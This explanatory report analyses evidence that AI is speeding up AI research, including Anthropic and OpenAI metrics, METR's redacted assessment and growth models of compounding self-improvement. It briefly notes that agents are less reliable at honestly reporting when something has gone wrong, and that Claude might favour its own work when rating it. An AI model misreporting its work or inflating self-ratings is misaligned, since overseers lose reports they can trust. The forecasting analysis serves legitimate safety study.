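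### From writing code to directing and checking it

People can report what they do all day more reliably than they can estimate what they would have done without AI. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how technical work has changed, and records of their sessions with agents can confirm some of it. The reports are also reasonable evidence that AI is useful and of which tasks it helps with most, but they can't establish the size of the gain.

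In Anthropic's 2025 study, which included interviews with 53 staff, many engineers described a shift from writing code to managing agents. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job. By May 2026, another Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Engineers in the study tended to hand over work that was boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and they kept most design decisions for themselves. Their answers were not anonymous, so some may have exaggerated how much Claude helped.

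Anthropic's records show the same shift. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. But more than half of the staff surveyed that August said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to understand and fix code they had not written.

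*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) is a much larger study that covers use outside the company. It used a language model to list the main decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and judge who made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, so people's share of planning across all use of the tool is probably lower.

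The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%.

Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to code. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software and related occupations ended in success confirmed by the transcript, for example with passing tests, compared with 29% for everyone else. The gap was wider between novices at the particular task, who met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate skill or better, who met it in 28 to 33%. But the classifier rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the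 code afterwards.

Workers also ask one another for less help, as the fall in questions at OpenAI suggested. One Anthropic employee took 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude instead of colleagues. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed, but some senior engineers missed having junior ones come to them for advice. One of these engineers admitted that the junior staff were getting better answers and learning faster. Another employee, quoted in 2026, missed the small favours between colleagues, each of which had created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness".

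Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether losing the habit of coding matters. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Some staff now solve occasional problems without Claude to stay in practice, while others do not expect to need those skills again. The study shows that people worry about losing skills, but it cannot show how much they have lost because Anthropic did not test anyone's ability.

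The more serious worry is supervision, because checking an agent's code takes much of the same skill as writing it. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a talented junior colleague. Only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

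## Company measurements and an outside assessment of faster AI research

Surveys and trials measure individuals, but AI companies can measure a whole research organisation because they have records of all the code their staff merge, how long their agents run, and how well their unreleased models score on tests. Code and running time are easy to count, but they only show how busy people and agents are. Whether the models are improving faster is more important but harder to determine.

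### Code and running time

Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa calculates that if the new lines are as good as the old ones, the increase would still mean that each researcher's output more than doubled.

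Claude's share of the code also doesn't show how much human work it has replaced. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude writes exactly 80% of them, the engineer still writes 160 lines by hand, more than before. Hand-written code has declined only if Claude's share is above

$$1 - \frac{100}{800} = 87.5\%$$

The "more than 80%" figure could be on either side of that line, since some of Claude's code replaces code people used to write and some is extra.

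OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run, counting every eight hours as one agent-workday. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the total for agents was lower than the total for people. The count includes subagents, which are started by other agents, and agents running at the same time count separately. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of running time per human workday. A researcher could reach that by running four agents for a little over six hours each.

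An agent that makes no progress for three hours adds as much to this count as one that solves a hard problem in three hours. A faster model would lower the count by finishing the same work sooner. The steep rise since June is good evidence that researchers find agents worth running, especially given the cost. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. But "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff, and the count leaves out some agent use.

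The number of experiments is a slightly more direct measure of research results. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may account for only part of the increase. It expects progress to rise more slowly than these counts, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

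Total computing use can also hide a major disruption. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total computing use therefore showed almost no change, although much of the work on OpenAI's newest model had stopped.

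### The "research intern" milestone

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

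The intern definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need, so an agent that finishes only one three-day task in five could meet it. OpenAI's records suggest that agents still often get help even on successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than those in the definition. Human interns need help too, so the name is fair. But the milestone is better evidence of the kind of work OpenAI now gives to agents than of how reliably they do it.

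The step from intern to researcher is probably larger than it sounds, because a researcher has to work out which tasks are worth doing instead of being given well-defined ones. Agents still do very little of the high-level planning in OpenAI's research.

### Who leads the work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates Claude's role in each part of the company's AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, and that no part it measured was at the highest level, which is for work Claude does fully autonomously.

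AI leading the work seems close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale for research tasks, and full autonomy seems close to a 5. Who leads the work is a better question than who typed the code, because an engineer who plans every change and dictates it to Claude is still in charge.

The difficulty is that Claude also did much of the rating. A model might favour its own work, but honest mistakes alone could distort the result. Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the work, and the rater gets one case in ten wrong in each direction. The index would then show

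$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 26\%$$

Claude's true share would be 20%, and the other six points would come from mistakes. The mistakes don't cancel out, because four times as many cases can be overrated as underrated. To correct for this, Anthropic would need people to rate a sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

Errors of this kind matter more when forecasters extend the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If a newer Claude rates more generously than an older one, some of the upward trend will come from the change in rater.

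### METR's access to Anthropic's data

METR, which ran the developer trials, studied results directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building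 AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR had much deeper access in the November assessment than it usually gets. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could also edit the text of the September summary. In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the removals mattered.

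Scores for unreleased models help with a problem METR (2026) described in July, that a rise in capabilities is a late sign of faster research. The rise appears only after a developer has built the improvements into a model, and outsiders have to wait longer, until the company releases that model.

### What the capability index measures

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. No single test can track progress for long, because models eventually get almost everything right. The index combines many tests by giving each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. The expected score is

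$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that reward models use, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Models can then share a scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend in METR's graph as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test with an $\alpha_b$ of 0.1. After a year at the earlier pace, its successor would score $\sigma(1.5) \approx 82\%$. After a year at the recent pace, it would score $\sigma(2.9) \approx 95\%$. The extra 14 index points add only 13 percentage points on this test, and another 14 would add less than 4. The index therefore needs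 a steady supply of harder tests to measure the strongest models well.

In spring 2026, AECI covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connected the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's published ones. Because many of the tests have clear right answers, METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", the kind on which AI agents already did best in research benchmarks. Even if the pace doubled on such tasks, it may not have doubled on others, such as choosing research directions.

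### How much faster the models improved

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all its evidence, METR estimates that the pace has about doubled, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval covers the scatter of the scores around the trend, but the answer also depends on choices about how to fit the trend, such as where to put the break point. In Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, changing where the earlier trend ends can more than double the speedup. dprkay used METR's graph to try another pattern, in which scores jump when the Mythos models arrive and then rise along a steeper line.

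| Way of fitting the trend | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, before the latest unreleased models (Mowshowitz) | about 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Mythos Preview's scores, with various break points (Forecasting AI Futures) | 1.86 to 4.28 |

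Every estimate in the table shows some acceleration, but the smallest is only 10%. METR gives two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and is a reason to trust the 1.9 less. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.4 is less reliable. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

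A single large jump does not necessarily mean that research has become permanently faster. Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Mythos Preview might simply be a larger model than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. Mowshowitz argues that this view was reasonable when only public models were known, but that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper climb. dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits the data, but says that a jump followed by a more modest acceleration fits quite well.

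dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they are not really separate confirmation of the trend.

### Could reasoning models explain it?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be a late repetition of OpenAI's. This explanation doesn't depend on AI systems helping with the research. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its models then began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement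 also roughly doubled. On this view, each company accelerated once, when it adopted this training method.

Other evidence supports the first half of this argument. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capabilities had sped up compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Two straight lines with a break between them fit the data best. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that break, so a change in training can double a company's pace without much help from AI.

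METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. However, according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also stayed roughly constant, so the effect of a new training method doesn't necessarily fade within a year.

OpenAI's progress is a useful test of the two explanations. OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily, so if AI help were doubling the pace of progress, its models' improvement should have sped up a second time. nostalgebraist sees no second doubling of that pace in the public scores. This is the strongest public evidence against METR's explanation, but it is not decisive, because OpenAI's heaviest use of agents began only in June 2026 and the public scores leave out its unreleased models.

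### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It describes this judgement as substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes research

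$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.67$$

times as fast as it would be without AI. "Twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different claims, and METR's central figures support only the first. This calculation assumes that the causes simply add up, which may not be true if AI and other improvements strengthen each other.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% is too high because it leaves out experiment compute. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas and code, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress $S$ depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and on experiment compute $K$:

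$$S \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone would make progress $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$ times as fast, a gain equal to 46% of the acceleration from doubling both. Tadepalli also estimates that AI's share is below half.

This objection concerns experiment compute, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer it. But the two sides may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI is an indirect cause of whatever that compute achieved. An estimate of what would have happened without AI should count this indirect effect, though someone deciding what to regulate may prefer to separate the effects of AI and compute. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be an effective way to slow progress.

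### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for its view of AI's role.

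Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a leading company trains its models would be valuable to competitors. But the redactions remove the part of the case that might settle the argument with nostalgebraist or Tadepalli, leaving readers with a capability index whose result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's overall judgement may deserve more weight than the public evidence alone would justify, because people who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than people who find what they expected. METR had previously criticised Anthropic's evidence on the same subject, and its team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

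The private evidence is also inconclusive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all METR staff on the project shared the estimate of a doubled pace.

Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has otherwise had to rely mainly on AI companies for details about the technology and its risks. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report. That would let lawmakers examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors, though few of them could judge it without technical help.

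### Whether Anthropic has crossed its warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

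This threshold addresses an earlier criticism. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had considered full automation but not the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before then.

Anthropic's next public risk report, in August, described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the speedup was measured against how fast the work would go without AI. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a factor of just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

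The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate but gave readers little idea how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

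By the autumn, Anthropic was less confident that it was below the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Based on the published numbers, the first condition is about as likely to be met as not. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, its interval extends well above and below 2, and its overall judgement is "around twice". The policy's baseline may also be more demanding than METR's, because the fastest sustained pace before AI helped could be higher than the average from March 2024 to October 2025. On the other hand, the condition is met once Anthropic expects a doubling, even if it has not yet observed one.

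Whether the second condition is met depends on how strictly one reads it. METR's 80% is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of the acceleration, but not if AI alone has to double the pace, because METR's central figures imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.67. Tadepalli's lower share would weaken the case further, since the policy explicitly excludes acceleration from computing power. Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it relies on the looser reading and on trust in evidence that Anthropic has not published.

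### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" warning level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This standard is about help to individual researchers, so a company could reach it well before its overall progress doubled.

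OpenAI's research intern seems to come close to that description. A system that completes tasks lasting a few days does some of what a mid-career engineer does, and researchers can run several copies at once. But agents are still less reliable than a good engineer at noticing when a task is badly specified and honestly reporting when something has gone wrong, so a strict judge could reasonably rate the intern just below High.

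The next level, "Critical", is much further away. A model reaches it by fully automating AI research, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. If METR's estimate for Anthropic also held for OpenAI, OpenAI's progress would be about twice as fast as before, short of the fivefold speedup the second route requires.

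## Models of whether AI research by AI compounds

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how much each round of improvement would add to the next. Forecasters have since tried to work this out with simple equations. Nobody has measured the most important inputs well, so the equations can't settle whether AI research will keep accelerating, but they help explain why people who look at the same evidence expect such different futures.

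### Speeding up part of the work

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share $p$ of the work runs $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Suppose agents do 80% of research work ten times as fast as people. A project that took 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the part that people still do and 8 for the rest, so it goes $100/28 \approx 3.6$ times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would only raise this to 5, because the 20 hours remain. If the tenfold agents did 90% of the work instead, the project would go 5.3 times as fast, so a slightly wider range of tasks helps more here than any increase in the agents' speed.

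Amdahl's law assumes that nobody can make up for a slow task by doing more of a fast one. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, which allowed some of this substitution, was that an eightfold rise in code produced a 2.8-fold rise in research output. Amdahl's law gives only a 1.8-fold rise if coding is half the job. The real gain probably falls between the two, since researchers who can write code quickly can test five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best.

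Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe often talked past each other because they expected different things to happen to the work AI can't yet do. Some expected people to keep doing it, inventing research programmes and running data centres while progress remained manageable. Others expected it to shrink with each new model, as productivity gains grew from 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. Research might also keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, and progress could then be very fast with people still central to it. Or AI might take over nearly all the work and capabilities might still level off, because each round of research yields too little to drive the next.

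### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, and infers how much faster the researchers must be. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computing power therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

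Call the old rate of capability growth 1, and suppose algorithms supplied a share $s$ of it, leaving $1-s$ for training compute. If total growth rises to 2 while training compute grows as before, algorithms must now supply $2-(1-s) = 1+s$. They must therefore improve

$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

times as fast as they used to. For $s = 0.6$, that is $1.6/0.6 \approx 2.7$. Cotra puts it at roughly 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

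Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, a 2.67-fold speedup then requires $2.67^2 \approx 7.1$ times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9.

The final correction accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and companies are still hiring people at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. Suppose each improvement now takes 20% more research than it would have at the old pace. Labour must then rise by a further factor of $1.2^2 = 1.44$, from 7.1 to about 10. Cotra also arrives at about 10, calls it very uncertain, and notes that it is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report.

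That agreement is weaker than it looks, because each step could easily have given a lower figure. In the AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. With $s = 0.6$, a rise to 1.7 requires 4.7 times the labour, before the correction for harder ideas.

The share $s$ may also be higher than 0.6. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how many it used. The larger the share of past growth that came from algorithms, the less algorithmic progress has to speed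 up to double total growth.

Experiment compute makes the biggest difference. As Tadepalli argues, a company has good reason to buy more of it when AI makes researchers more productive. If compute grew in step with labour, there would be nothing to reconcile.

| Algorithms' share of the old growth | Speedup algorithms need | Labour needed if experiment compute kept to its old trend | Labour needed if experiment compute rose in step |
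|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 times | 9.0 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.6 | 2.7 times | 7.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.8 | 2.25 times | 5.1 times | 2.25 times |

A doubled pace is thus compatible with an uplift of about 2 to 10. The low end is close to Kwa's spring estimate of 2.5, and the high end matches the staff's own reports. In either case, Cotra's basic point holds that AI must speed up researchers by more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress.

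### The condition for compounding

An uplift of 10 could still be a one-off gain. Whether it leads to further gains depends on how quickly improvements get harder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{S'}{S} = R\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $S$, also called algorithmic efficiency. $R$ is research effort, which combines labour and compute, and $\beta$ measures how fast improvements get harder as $S$ rises. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a company must multiply its research effort by $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ for every doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Equivalently, each doubling of effort supports $1/\beta = 2$ doublings of efficiency.

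If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research work. If this doubles research effort, the next improvement comes sooner than the last when $1/\beta$ is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Progress then compounds. Otherwise, it slows down.

Kwa assumes that $\beta$ lies between 0.3 and 1, which means each doubling of effort yields between 1 and 3.3 doublings of efficiency. Twice as many AI researchers on the same chips do not have twice the compute for experiments, so compounding is not as close to certain as this range alone makes it look. If doubling labour multiplies research effort by only $2^{a}$, compounding requires $a$ to exceed $\beta$. The table assumes $\beta = 0.4$ and an initial efficiency doubling time of 5.2 months, which matches the fivefold yearly gain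 Kwa assumes for January 2026.

| Effect of doubling AI labour | Second doubling of efficiency | Third doubling | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort doubles ($a = 1$) | 3.4 months | 2.3 months | Infinite efficiency after about 15 months in all |
| Effort rises 1.41 times ($a = 0.5$) | 4.8 months | 4.5 months | Infinite efficiency after more than six years |
| Effort rises 1.23 times ($a = 0.3$) | 5.5 months | 5.9 months | Growth keeps slowing |

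Efficiency can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point, but in the top row that could happen after an enormous change. The three rows differ only in how far labour can substitute for experiments. Cotra's equal weights correspond to $a = 0.5$ and Tadepalli's model to $a = 0.55$, while Kwa's assumptions put $a$ between about 0.1 and 0.35. More efficient training methods may also let experiments use less compute, which would raise $a$, although a company still needs large runs to test whether an idea works at large scale.

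### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The obvious way to estimate $\beta$ is from historical data. If software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives $1/\beta$. Both rates are uncertain. Estimates of efficiency growth vary hugely, even though it is the better studied of the two.

An often-cited 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to pre-train a model to a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. A 2025 successor, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered only models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and estimated a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year.

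If research effort tripled every year and efficiency also tripled, efficiency would double once for each doubling of effort, which is the border between compounding and slowing down. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, it would double 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, and if it rose 16-fold, 2.5 times.

The highest estimates rely heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's analysis objected. The developers of both models are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models matched them with much less compute because there was so much waste to remove. The estimates are therefore useful for judging how fast followers catch up, but they are weak evidence of how fast the leaders are finding new methods.

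The lower estimates have a different problem because they rely on a smooth annual rate fitted to a few jumps, which is a poor guide to what thousands of AI researchers would find next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* traces a large part of past gains to the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer in 2017 and 2018. The transformer's advantage grows with model size, so the measured gain depends on the size of the models compared. Another part came in 2022, when researchers corrected a single mistake about how to balance model size against the amount of training data.

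### Almost full automation without an explosion

Kwa's model shows that AI could take over nearly all AI research even if the gains never compound. It uses Amdahl's law in its strictest form, with agents so fast that automated tasks take no time. If $f$ is the automated share, people get through $1/(1-f)$ times as much. Kwa then assumes that $f$ follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Combining the two gives a simple formula for the uplift to labour:

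$$\frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}$$

Here $CS$ is effective compute (compute times software efficiency), $E$ is its level when half the tasks are automated, and $v$ measures how strongly automation increases as models improve. Automating 99% of tasks means an uplift of 100. If $1/v$ is 3, near the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute must grow from $E$ by a factor of $99^3$, or about 970,000. At the starting growth rates of 5 times a year for software efficiency and 2.6 times a year for compute, that takes a little over five years.

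Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research by January 2026. Across many simulations with different inputs, the median date for 99% automation was 2032, and research output reached 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

None of this requires compounding. Under Kwa's assumptions, a doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by at most $2^{0.23}$, even with the most favourable values of every input. That exponent is smaller than $\beta$, which is at least 0.3, so software feedback alone would always fade. The model reaches 99% because companies keep adding chips and staff, with AI's contribution on top.

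Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note called the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040, and doubted that measurements of uplift would narrow the range much. The critic seems right about the confidence, because the simulations vary the inputs but keep the same S-shaped curve, which assumes that better models will automate the last tasks about as readily as they did earlier ones. People who expect some tasks to keep needing humans reject that assumption. Kwa also says that the inputs are educated guesses and that the model probably can't be tested against past data, because AI automated so little before 2025.

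### The case for an explosion within two years

The AI Futures Project, known for the AI 2027 scenario, has revised its forecasts several times in the past year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

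*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) uses a simple calculation to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. It assumes that the extra output due to AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that coders were then twice as fast with AI, that the extra output doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra output would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be late 2027.

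The METR assessment then changed the forecast sharply. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, which is close to what Cotra calls parity. They also estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

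| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

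The dates are close together, but the methods rely on the same few sources at Anthropic, including informal staff reports and an index that Claude helped to rate. If those sources are exaggerated, most of the dates are too early. When a forecaster had thought a result only 4% likely, that is a reason to question the result as well as the forecast. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, and readers can't check its main evidence. Lifland and colleagues may be right to trust METR over their own model, but one heavily redacted estimate is weak support for 2027.

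Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by extrapolating that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which offers some support for such views. But Toner and colleagues had warned that when nobody has observed a bottleneck, it is hard to know whether none exists or one has yet to take effect.

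### What could hold it back

Compute for experiments is the most concrete candidate for a bottleneck. Chips need factories to make them and electricity to run them, so their number can't grow as fast as the number of AI researchers, since more efficient software lets more of those researchers run on the same chips. In Kwa's faster simulations, which reach 99% automation around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than coders have today.

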